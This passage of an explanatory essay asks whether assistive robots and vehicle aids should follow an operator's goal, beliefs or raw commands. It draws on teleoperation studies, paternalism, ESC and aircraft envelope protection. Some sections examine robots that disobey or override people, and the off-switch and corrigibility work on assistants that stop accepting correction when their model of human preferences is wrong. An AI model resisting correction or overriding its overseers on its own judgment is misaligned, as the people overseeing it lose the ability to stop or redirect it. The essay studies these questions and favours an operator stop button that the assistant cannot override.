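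Twenty people flew 50 attempts with this copilot and 50 with a standard one that lacked the reward for control. They landed 33% of the time with the first and 17% with the second. Players' comments suggest that the first copilot gave them less control over the side thrusters but made the craft slower and more stable, which helped them steer to the site. It therefore changed the flight in much the same way as dynamics transfer, even though it had no model of the player's beliefs. Too much weight on control made the copilot hover instead of landing, so slowing the craft helps only up to a point.

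The assistant in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) is the closest to a plain stabiliser. It adds corrections to the pilot's commands, and is trained to keep them as small as possible while meeting a set standard for avoiding crashes. It receives no information about the pilot's goal or beliefs. The same assistant improved people's success at both landing between the flags and flying to a target in mid-air.

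*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) tested a different kind of copilot, which intervenes only at selected moments. According to Wizwand's *Human-in-the-loop Control on Lunar Lander*, people landed successfully in 14% of attempts alone, 68.2% with a standard copilot and 91.7% with the selective one. We can't use these percentages to rank the copilots against dynamics transfer, because the experiments differed in their players, amount of practice and versions of the game. But they do show that a copilot can help people land far more often without modelling what they believe about the game.

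So slowing and steadying the craft could plausibly explain much, perhaps all, of the improvement in 2018. The evidence for a false belief is stronger in Reddy and colleagues' simulations, where the researchers chose the belief. The simulated user with scrambled buttons, for example, had no time pressure and nothing to stabilise, so dynamics transfer helped because it unscrambled the buttons.

An experiment with people could separate the explanations by comparing dynamics transfer with an assistant that slows the craft by the same 30% but ignores the player's internal model. If both worked equally well, inferring that model would add nothing. An even better test would use a machine that is more sluggish than people expect, because dynamics transfer would then have to make it respond faster, and slowing it down could not explain any benefit. People in Stavropoulos and colleagues' steering experiment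 adjusted too little when the control became more sluggish, so they presumably expected more response than they got.

Testing a second task would also help, and one of the paper's NeurIPS 2018 reviewers suggested hovering. An internal model learned from landings should still be useful for hovering if it describes what the player believes about the craft.

### Tests since 2018

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the lander study, a test of the full method on a physical robot, or a direct comparison with goal-based assistance. Reddy's dissertation reports the original study again but adds no robot test. The later work tests parts of the idea.

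The closest robot experiment is in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control* (Li, Losey and colleagues, 2020). Ten people used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint arm. A neural network translated each joystick movement into an input for the arm's existing controller. Li and colleagues trained the network to minimise the average distance between the state the person intended and the state the arm reached. Dynamics transfer has the same aim when the dynamics are deterministic.

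They found out what people expected by asking them. The robot made a movement, and the person showed which joystick input they would have used to produce it. People answered 7 such questions for steering around an obstacle, 10 for pouring from a cup into two bowls, and 30 for picking up a cup and pouring from it. To fill the gaps between so few answers, the training also encouraged three properties that people tend to expect of a control:

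- A bigger push should produce a proportionally bigger movement.
- The opposite push should undo the movement.
- The same push should do similar things in similar positions.

With all three, people finished the tasks faster, moved the arm along shorter paths and spent less time undoing their own movements than with the original controller. They also rated the control as more natural and said they would choose it again. With a network trained on their answers alone, people did worse, and in the worst case they got stuck because no joystick input moved the arm in the direction they wanted. A poor estimate of what someone expects can therefore leave them unable to make movements they need.

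This is good evidence that matching a person's expectations makes a robot easier to use. It is weaker evidence about correcting false beliefs, because the participants were choosing how they wanted an unfamiliar control to work and did not already have a settled misunderstanding of the arm. Li and colleagues also compared their method only with other joystick mappings, so we don't know how it would compare with an assistant that inferred which bowl the person wanted.

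The second property would also cause trouble on the cart. If the operator pushes the stick fully forward for a second and then pulls it fully back for a second, the speed returns to zero but the cart ends up a metre further along. The simulated arm in Li and colleagues' paper had no inertia, since its joints moved at whatever speed the controller set.

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, argue that dynamics transfer wrongly attributes every poor command to a wrong internal model, and that it never really shares control because the software always issues the final command. Their own system distinguishes mistakes about what a control does from physical slips, and it intervenes only when it can infer the person's intent with fairly high confidence.

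They tested it with a sip-and-puff device, which some people with severe motor impairments use to steer a wheelchair by breathing through a straw. Hard and soft sips and puffs give four inputs. The probability that the user wants action a, given that the device measured input m, is

p(a | m) ∝ p(a) Σ_i p(m | i) p(i | a)

where i is the input the user meant to make. The term p(i | a) describes the user's idea of which input produces which action, p(m | i) describes their slips, and p(a) is how likely the action is at this point in the task.

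Suppose a hard puff switches the direction of control and a soft puff moves the robot. The user remembers this correctly 90% of the time, their hard puffs come out soft 30% of the time, and their soft puffs come out soft 95% of the time. The probability of measuring a soft puff is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.365 if they want to switch, and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885 if they want to move. If the route makes it 90% likely that they want to switch, that probability is still 79% after a soft puff. The system would then replace the soft puff with a hard one if its confidence threshold is no higher than 79%.

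Gopinath and colleagues had ten people steer a simulated robot along set paths with a system that either corrected suspect inputs, blocked them or left them alone. With correction, people finished fastest and succeeded in the most trials, and they preferred it. Blocking took longer than no assistance because people had to stop and work out the right input. But the participants had trained on the controls until they reached a minimum standard, so the system was mostly correcting slips. It also needed to know the path, which an assistant using dynamics transfer doesn't. In the researchers' simulations, correction helped less when the user was more confused about the controls, but that confusion was random rather than a consistent false belief.

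More recent work has mostly taken other approaches. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) also tries to make a robot move as the user expects, but its designers decide in advance what the user expects, for instance that pushing the joystick right should move the robot right. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues use simulated people to study how a robot could teach its real dynamics to the operator. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) tested a new form of assistance on 20 people, but compared it with two other methods that plan ahead and adjust the assistant's share of control. Reddy and colleagues have published their code, so another group could rerun the lander study and add a stabiliser and a goal-based assistant to the comparison.

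## Should the machine follow the operator's goal, belief or command?

Whether the machine should follow the operator's goal, belief or command depends on who is wrong and about what. If the operator has a sound plan and misjudges only how the device responds, pursuing the goal and producing the movement the operator expects have much the same result. If the misjudgement has shaped the plan itself, it is better to pursue the goal. An assistant that doesn't know the goal does better to produce the expected movement or follow the command, and one whose own model of the device is wrong may do best to follow the command. Nobody appears to have compared the three options experimentally across these situations, so these conclusions rest mainly on worked examples and theory.

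### Where the options diverge

Suppose the operator of a robot arm wants to put a cup on a shelf but thinks pushing the stick forward raises the gripper, when it actually lowers it. The operator's plan to lift the cup, move it over the shelf and set it down is sound. An assistant that knows the goal is the shelf raises the gripper. One that uses dynamics transfer does the same, because the operator expected the gripper to go up. Only an assistant that obeys the command pushes the cup into the table. Since the goal and the belief lead to the same correction here, a designer can use whichever is easier to estimate. But an assistant that infers the goal by taking the downward commands at face value will look for a goal on the table.

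Suppose the cart's operator wants to park at a mark one metre short of a wall, and still believes that the cart stops as soon as the stick returns to the centre. Approaching at 2 m/s and letting go at the mark therefore seems safe. Dynamics transfer makes the cart move as the operator expects, so it keeps the cart at 2 m/s until the operator lets go. The assistant then brakes as hard as it can, but the cart needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. An assistant given the mark as the goal starts braking 2 metres before it.

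Dynamics transfer fails here because it looks only one step ahead. Reddy and colleagues define the operator's intent as the next state they want, but this operator wants to be moving fast only because of a false belief about what happens afterwards. An assistant can still use that belief as evidence to infer the operator's goal, then pursue the goal under the real dynamics.

A false belief about where something is can spoil a plan in the same way. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is. Helping him move as he expects would only help him search the wrong place. The robot says nothing while the false belief makes no difference, and fetches the apple from the refrigerator once the belief stops him finding it. Waiting does little harm with an apple, but with the cart, the false belief causes no visible trouble until it is too late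 to brake.

Pursuing the goal does most harm when the assistant has the wrong one. Zurek and colleagues had 11 people control a simulated arm from a keyboard. In one task they reached for a target that wasn't on the arm's list of goals, and in another they tried to pour from a cup, a skill the arm didn't have. Ordinary policy blending pulled them towards a listed goal near their path. In the pouring task it forced people to the wrong place and stopped them pouring, yet the movements still scored well for efficiency, probably because the assistant smoothed out people's uneven commands. When the confidence check handed control back, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, and did about as well as with no assistance.

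Those participants had practised with the arm, so raw control was enough for them. Someone who misjudged how the arm responds would repeat their old errors once they had raw control again. If the assistant had a good estimate of the movement that person expected, producing that movement would be better than following the raw command, and dynamics transfer can do this without a list of goals. Zurek and colleagues' system can also learn a missing goal, and in this study it did so from five demonstrations. But an operator with a wrong internal model may demonstrate the mistake along with the goal.

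Finally, the assistant may be the one with the wrong model. Say the cart's brakes have worn, so that full braking slows it by only 0.5 m/s every second. The operator has noticed, and pulls the stick fully back 4 metres before the mark while travelling at 2 m/s, which is exactly right. The assistant still assumes brakes twice as strong:

- If it pursues the goal, it treats the early braking as a mistake and waits until the cart is 2 metres from the mark. The cart stops 2 metres too late.
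- If it uses dynamics transfer, it sees that the operator expects to slow by 0.5 m/s every second and applies half the braking to match. The worn brakes deliver half of that again, and the cart passes the mark at 1.4 m/s.
- If it obeys, the cart stops on the mark.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a robot that knows a person's preferences exactly can choose something the person knows to be disastrous, if the person has a key fact that the robot lacks.

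### How sure does the assistant have to be?

An assistant can't observe which of these situations it is in, so it has to act on a probability. Suppose that a right correction gains 10 compared with obeying, and a wrong one loses 30. If the probability that the correction is right is p, the expected gain from correcting is

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

This is positive only when p is above 0.75, so the assistant should correct only when it is more than 75% sure. In general, the threshold is L / (G + L), where G is the gain from a right correction and L is the loss from a wrong one. If G and L are equal, the assistant needs to be more than 50% sure. If a wrong correction loses 990 and a right one gains 10, it needs to be more than 99% sure.

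Medicine has used this kind of calculation for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and order a test in between. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies similar reasoning to software that guesses what its user wants, but the software asks the user a question instead of ordering a test.

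Suppose the operator always answers correctly, but asking takes time and distracts them, which reduces the gain by 2. The expected gain from asking is then 10p − 2, because the assistant corrects only when it should.

| Probability that the correction is right | Obey | Ask first | Correct at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −26 | Obey |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Ask |
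| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | Correct |

With these numbers, asking is best anywhere between 20% and about 93%, but two things narrow that range in practice. First, there is often no time to ask, since a cart 2 metres from its mark and moving at 2 m/s has to brake now. Second, a poorly worded question can get a misleading answer. If the assistant asks "Shall I brake?", an operator who thinks the cart will stop by itself will say no. "Do you want to stop at the mark?" is a better question because the operator can answer it without understanding the stick.

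The rule also depends on the assistant's probability being accurate. In the earlier example of the two targets, the assistant was 90% sure of the wrong one, so it would have passed the 75% test. If an assistant is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%, each correction it makes at that confidence loses 6 on average.

Being in control may matter to the operator even when the correction is right, and the calculation so far leaves this out. We could include it by subtracting a penalty for every override. A penalty of 5 raises the threshold from 75% to 87.5%. With a penalty of 10, the assistant should never intervene, because even a certain success gains only 10. But it is hard to say what the penalty should be based on, and some people would refuse to trade control for a better-parked cart.

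The rule also treats each correction as a separate event. A real assistant decides many times a second and can reverse a gentle correction if the operator pushes back, so it can reasonably start one on weaker evidence than a sudden, irreversible correction would need. But an operator who never sees the consequences of a mistake may keep making it, which is a reason to correct less readily.

### The unsafe bridge

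The best-known argument for overriding someone in their own interest comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what you want, and he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, the cart's operator doesn't want to hit the wall.

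In his next sentence, Mill limits the argument to cases where harm is certain. When there is only a danger of harm, he says, only the person facing it can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn him but not stop him. He makes an exception for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly. An operator in the middle of a difficult landing may well be that absorbed. But if ordinary concentration counts, operators lose the right to take a risk whenever the work gets hard, which is when their judgement may matter most.

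With a good model of the cart, an assistant can be nearly certain that the cart will not stop before the wall. Mill takes for granted that the person doesn't want the result, but the assistant is usually less sure of that. Someone steering a demolition robot, for example, may intend to hit the wall. Mill's argument therefore supports automatic braking where hardly anyone could want the outcome, but gives much less support to steering an operator towards one of several cups.

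These limits also apply only to interference for the operator's own good. If the cart is about to hit a bystander, the assistant is protecting somebody else, and Mill accepts that society may restrain people from harming others.

Later philosophers distinguished several kinds of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains soft paternalism with a version of the bridge example in which the traveller speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. The entry also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window believing he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks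 it important to be spontaneous.

The man at the window has a wrong internal model because he wants to reach the ground gently but is wrong about what jumping will do. Correcting an operator's false belief about the dynamics is among the easiest kinds of paternalism to defend because it leaves the operator's goals unchanged. It may not be paternalism at all if the operator chose to switch the assistance on, since the usual definition requires acting without the person's consent.

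An opponent of overriding can answer that consenting to use a system does not mean consenting to everything it does, particularly when it changes commands without telling anyone. Kantians go further and hold that taking a decision away from a competent adult is wrong, however mistaken the decision, because it treats the person as a means to their own good. A defender of overriding can reply that people who know their own weaknesses would agree to some interference in advance, as many accept seat belt laws. An operator who knows that people underestimate inertia has a similar reason to accept help with braking.

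Soft paternalism allows a short interruption to inform a person, who then decides. Mill similarly approved of compulsory warning labels on poisons because, he argued, no buyer could want to be unaware that the thing is poisonous. This principle would justify stopping the cart, explaining the stick and handing back control, but it gives weaker support to an assistant that silently corrects the same operator for years.

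### Should robots be obedient?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put the dispute into mathematics. In their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome is worth, and the robot has to learn this from the orders. The person sometimes gives a bad order, and costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. Milli and colleagues define the advantage of autonomy as

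Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

where R is the reward and E the average over everything uncertain. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot acting on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, provided its model of the person is right. It also proves that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person always gives the best order. With an imperfect person, a robot that always obeys therefore does worse than it could. The less reliable the person is, the more a robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it takes longer to learn the person's preferences from noisier orders.

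A robot can outperform the person it learns from because random errors cancel out. Suppose an operator repeatedly chooses between the same two routes and orders the better one 70% of the time. After enough orders, the robot can work out which route the operator prefers and take it every time. But if a false belief about the machine leads the operator to order the worse route 70% of the time, a robot that treats the errors as random will conclude that the operator prefers the worse route and take it every time, whereas a robot that obeyed each order would take the better route 30% of the time.

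The theorems give less support to correcting a person's wrong internal model than the main result suggests. Milli and colleagues assume that the person's errors are random. They also simplify the problem so that the robot's action has no effect on the next situation, which leaves no dynamics for the person to misjudge. The general lesson that a robot with the right model of a person's errors can improve on the person's orders still applies.

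In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out features that the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an arm whose model omits spilling might speed up an operator who is moving slowly because the cup is full. Irrelevant extra features did far less damage. The robot obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. So a designer who is unsure what operators care about should include too many features rather than too few.

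Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so a robot that fits preferences only to the orders it has received should nearly always agree with the first one. If it often disagrees with first orders, it is probably missing features and should obey. In simulation, a robot that obeyed ten orders while running this test did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

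Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors, so a defender of obedience can say that the machine may have to obey indefinitely. But obedience also relies on a model of the operator, one in which their commands are already the best ones, and that model is often wrong. In Backman and colleagues' drone experiment, for instance, pilots landed successfully far less often when the drone simply obeyed them. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

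### Letting the operator object

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an option between obeying and overriding, in which the robot announces what it intends to do and the person can stop it. Suppose a correction is right with probability 0.8 and, as before, gains 10 if right and loses 30 if wrong. Making it immediately gains 2 on average. If the operator can veto it and always judges correctly, only the good corrections go ahead, and the average gain rises to 8.

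Operators make mistakes, so let q be the probability that they judge a correction rightly, whether it is good or bad. The veto is then worth

0.8 × 10q − 0.2 × 30(1 − q) = 14q − 6

which beats acting at once if q is above about 57%. An assistant that is 99% sure needs a much better judge, one who is right about 97% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general pattern as a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. At one extreme is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, to whom nobody should give an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with a person who makes mistakes, a robot will keep deferring only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

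A wrong internal model is a particular problem when the operator can veto corrections. When the assistant brakes 2 metres early, the cart's operator will expect the cart to stop far short of the mark and is likely to cancel a correction that would have worked. This operator's decisions may be less accurate than chance when a correction matters. An assistant can make a good decision more likely by showing where the cart will stop, so that the operator judges the outcome rather than the braking.

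The off-switch problem belongs to a family called assistance games, in which a person and a machine work towards one reward that only the person knows. Assistance games differ from ordinary goal inference because the person may act partly to inform the machine. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for building in the video game Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the person's goal is less likely to be missing from the set than if the set were a few cups.

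Even with the right goal on the list, an operator may be unable to get through to the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand in a stack. To build shape A, the next block must go beside the stack. Shape B needs one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and puts a block beside the stack. Someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time, so the robot's new probability for A is

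b / (b + 0.5(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

where b was its probability before. If b was 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, and the robot finishes shape B. Placing the block on top would also have led to B. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of B, nothing the person can do will produce A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume the person is trying to be understood. A person who wanted B could have shown that by placing the block on top, so placing it beside the stack must mean A. They proved that this settles the goal in one step for a certain class of games, whatever the robot believed at first, and confirmed it with the blocks. Critics of such methods worry about people who are not trying to send a message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what people do.

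That answer is less reassuring when the operator misunderstands the device. To send a useful signal, a person has to know what their action will do and how the robot will interpret it. The cart's operator leaves the brakes alone because braking seems unnecessary, and an assistant that interprets this as a deliberate signal about the far target will become even more confident in its mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a related objection to assistance games, which were earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The first version of any system may contain errors, and people should be able to redirect it despite them. An assistant that accepts correction only because its model of human preferences implies it should may stop doing so if that model is wrong. This is a good reason to give the operator a stop button that the assistant cannot override.

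### Goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world

So far, the operator's goal has been something that exists regardless of what the operator believes, such as a cup on a shelf or a cart on a mark. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* is about goals that may make sense only within a person's own model of the world. His example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. What should a helper do if there are no ghosts?

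The problem extends beyond ghosts, because people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Wentworth describes a dilemma for any machine that tries to help. If it plans with the person's picture of the world, it will make bad predictions wherever that picture is wrong, but a better picture may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person wants.

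An operator's goal could itself depend on a false belief about the system. Someone who thinks of motion as a push that gradually runs out might want to wait until the cart's push has run out before unloading it. No such push exists, and on a track with negligible friction the wait would never end. Dynamics transfer avoids having to interpret this goal by slowing the cart gradually, as the operator expects. A goal-based assistant has to replace the goal with a physical state it can bring about. It would most naturally choose a cart at rest, since the operator presumably wants to unload safely, but it would be guessing at the operator's purpose.

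There is a case for planning with the operator's beliefs even when they look wrong. The operator has no reason to trust a plan that makes no sense to them, and the assistant's model may be the faulty one. An operator who thinks the assistant understands the cart better is no worse off under this approach. That trust is one of the operator's beliefs, so an assistant that plans with those beliefs will use its own model of the cart's physics.

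The case for using the more accurate model is that people revise their goals when they learn something. Once the operator understands that the cart will roll on indefinitely, they will ask for the brakes instead of waiting for the push to run out. An assistant could act now on the goal the operator would have after learning this, but it would have to predict that change of mind. The prediction needs assumptions about how people reason, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, these cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

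This is a small difficulty in most teleoperation, because operators usually want to move an object to a particular place, and the object and the place are the same in both models. When the assistant can't convincingly translate the goal from one model to the other, the situation is much the same as when the goal is missing from its list, and it is again safer to produce the movement the operator expects or simply follow the command.

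## What do corrective aids in cars and aircraft show?

Most new cars and airliners already contain software that can change the operator's commands. Their record suggests that correction works well when the software has a good model of the machine, reliable sensors and a narrow job. Electronic stability control probably prevents a large share of rollover crashes. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when an aid the pilots don't know about acts on a false sensor reading. But nobody designed these systems to test what happens when an operator's internal model is wrong, so they are better evidence about whether correction can be safe and acceptable than about why it helps.

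### How stability control corrects a skid

Electronic stability control (ESC) helps a driver whose car has begun to slide. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the US road safety agency's rule making ESC compulsory on new cars and light trucks, explains why drivers need it. In ordinary driving, a car turns in proportion to the steering wheel and responds almost at once. On a dry road, this holds up to a sideways acceleration of about half a g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Beyond that, the car turns more or less than the driver expects, and it can respond later. Ordinary drivers have almost no experience of this, so their internal model of the car becomes wrong in an emergency.

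ESC begins by calculating how fast the car would turn if the tyres had plenty of grip. In the version that *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) describes, the expected yaw rate, which is how fast the car's heading changes, is

r = uδ / [L(1 + u²/u_c²)]

Here u is the car's speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L is the distance between the axles. The characteristic speed, u_c, depends mainly on tyre stiffness and determines how much the steering's effect weakens as the car goes faster.

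Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles and a characteristic speed of 20 m/s is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the driver turns the front wheels 0.08 radians to the left, or about 4.6 degrees. The expected yaw rate is 20 × 0.08 / (2.7 × 2) = 0.30 radians per second, or 17 degrees per second. ESC compares this with the yaw rate that a sensor measures:

- If the car is turning at 25 degrees per second, its back end is sliding outwards. ESC brakes the right front wheel, which turns the nose back to the right.
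- If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, its front tyres are sliding. ESC brakes the left rear wheel, which turns the nose further left.

In both cases, ESC can also cut engine power to slow the car.

This is close to dynamics transfer, except that ESC uses the same model of driver expectations for everybody. NHTSA similarly says that, with ESC, the actions drivers learned in ordinary driving become the right ones in an emergency. ESC can do this without information about where the driver wants to go or where the road is, but without that information it can't help a driver who falls asleep and leaves the road.

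The tyres limit how much of the expected turn ESC can deliver. If μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, the yaw rate can't stay above μg/u. On snow with μ = 0.3, the limit for this car is 0.3 × 9.81 / 20 = 0.147 radians per second, or 8.4 degrees per second. This is half the yaw rate the driver expects, so ESC aims for the lower rate. The driver has steered for a bend with a radius of 68 metres, but the car can't turn more tightly than 136 metres at that speed. As NHTSA acknowledges, a car going much too fast will still drift off the road, though it shouldn't spin.

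Designers also have to decide how large a gap ESC should tolerate. *Implementation, validation and evaluation of an ESC system during a side impact* (Andersson, 2009) required that the system not intervene in normal driving or panic the driver. The controller in *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) filters out brief fluctuations and acts only when the remaining error passes a threshold. The threshold changes with speed, because a car going slowly round a tight corner can safely turn quickly.

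A threshold can't protect the driver from a wrong reference model. In the tests behind the tyre model, a high-performance summer tyre became 30% stiffer in cornering when its tread depth fell by 60%, and lost 20–25% of its stiffness as it went from cold to hot. If ESC uses a model of the original tyre, it may brake harshly in a manoeuvre the car could have handled. In a dangerous bend, it may control the car towards the wrong target and make it less stable. Updating the tyre model reduced these errors in simulation. The assistant on the cart with worn brakes also relied on a wrong model.

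### How many crashes it prevents

When NHTSA issued its rule in 2007, it estimated that ESC would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. It forecast that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it.

A more recent official estimate, Webb's (2025) *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, covers only single-vehicle rollovers, including those that happened after the vehicle hit something like a kerb. Webb compared 122 models before and after ESC became standard, using American police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015. After adjustment for speed and vehicle type, the risk was 47.7% lower with ESC (95% confidence interval 16% to 67%).

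Webb's data included only vehicles that had crashed, so the estimate compares the share of crashes that were rollovers, which is not quite the same as the risk of a rollover per mile. Webb also had to leave out more than half of the vehicles because the police had not recorded their speed.

Most earlier studies also lacked data on how far people had driven, so they compared crashes that ESC might prevent with crashes it could hardly affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose that for every 100 rear-end crashes, cars without ESC have 20 rollovers and cars with it have 10. The odds ratio is (10/100) / (20/100) = 0.5, which researchers would report as a 50% reduction in rollovers.

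af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, combined 23 studies, most of which used this method. The average reductions ranged from 38% to 75% for the main types of crash that ESC should prevent. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and studies that compared matching models found larger effects than those that compared all vehicles. Careful drivers may also have been more likely to buy cars with ESC, which would exaggerate its benefit. Drivers who trust ESC may take more risks, which would reduce the benefit over time. The meta-analysis found only weak signs of either.

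National trends are less encouraging. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), the same researchers, af Wåhlberg and Dorn, checked whether American fatal crashes from 1991 to 2021 had fallen as much as the earlier estimates implied. They found no effect on single-vehicle crashes and at best two-thirds of the expected effect on rollovers. If the expected reduction in rollovers was 50%, that means a reduction of about 33% at most. Using national trends avoids bias from differences between people who buy ESC and people who don't, but the trends also reflect everything else that changed on American roads over those 30 years. I would trust this study less than the matched comparisons on whether ESC works at all, but I would take seriously its evidence that those comparisons may overstate the benefit.

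Even with a reliable figure, we couldn't tell how much of the benefit comes from making the car respond as drivers expect, because ESC can also brake one wheel at a time, which no driver can do with a pedal. NHTSA points out that near the limit of grip, steering turns a car much less, even for an expert. Pennisi, Tingvall and colleagues found in police data from six countries that ESC prevented more single-vehicle injury crashes on wet or icy roads than on dry ones. Drivers' expectations are most likely to be wrong on wet or icy roads, but the extra braking control is also most useful there.

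Andersson's driving-simulator experiment suggests that expectations are only part of the explanation. Friends and other volunteers drove a simulated car that was hit from the side. Even when they knew the impact was coming, they lost control 45% of the time without ESC and 2% of the time with it. They may still have had a wrong internal model, because knowing about an impact is different from knowing how a sliding car responds. But the result suggests that many people would lose control even without the surprise. The lunar lander study left a similar doubt about why its assistance worked.

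### Aircraft that refuse a command

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. On an Airbus airliner in normal operation, pulling the sidestick back commands a load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight), and pushing it sideways commands a rate of roll. The pilot therefore commands how the aircraft moves, and the computers work out which surfaces to move and how far.

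The computers also enforce limits on the movement. Airbus (2023) lists limits on speed, on how steeply the aircraft can climb, dive or bank, and on load factor. Another limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back near a stall gets only as much climb as the limit allows.

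Flight envelope protection doesn't depend on what the pilot believes, so it responds the same way to a pilot who has misjudged the stall and one who means to go past it. For the Airbus A350, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) describes controls that prevent the pilot from exceeding the load limit "inadvertently or intentionally". The designers have decided in advance that no pilot should exceed that limit in normal operation.

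Boeing made a different decision for its 777. According to Aviation Today (1999), the aircraft has "soft" limits. As the pilot approaches one, warnings go off and the controls become heavier. According to a technical account that oldchina (2020) quotes on a pilots' forum, the wheel gets much harder to turn near the bank limit, but the pilot can overpower it by pushing harder. The resistance lets the pilot feel that the aircraft is about to leave its normal range, but the pilot still makes the final decision.

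The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. Aviation Today notes that an aircraft with a hard limit of 2.5 g should survive about 3.8 g, because its structure has a 50% safety margin. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet before its crew pulled out at around 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but saved it. A hard limit could have made that recovery impossible. But a limit on bank angle might have prevented the 747 from rolling into the dive. A hard limit also lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling.

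Regulators have accepted both designs. The FAA notes in its *Special Conditions* (2023) for the Airbus A321neo XLR that pilots may or may not be able to override such protections, depending on the design. It requires that the protections not unduly limit manoeuvring or hinder recovery if the aircraft exceeds its limits anyway.

Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Airbus gives no study design, and those aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. The figure also doesn't separate hard limits from soft ones, so it can't show which is safer.

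Protection can also leave pilots with a wrong internal model. Airbus says that its protections survive any single failure, but that several failures can disable some or all of them. In separate conditions for the A321neo XLR, the FAA reasons that the aircraft needs no stall warning in normal flight because the computers prevent a stall. If that protection fails, the pilot has an aircraft that can stall, perhaps after years of flying one that wouldn't.

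### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) began with much the same aim as dynamics transfer. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing designed it to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In principle, pilots could then keep using the internal model they had built on older aircraft.

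On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report a year later, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that MCAS had relied on false information from a single angle-of-attack sensor, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. A repair firm had miscalibrated the sensor, and Malaysiakini reported strong indications that Lion Air's maintenance staff had not tested it when they installed it.

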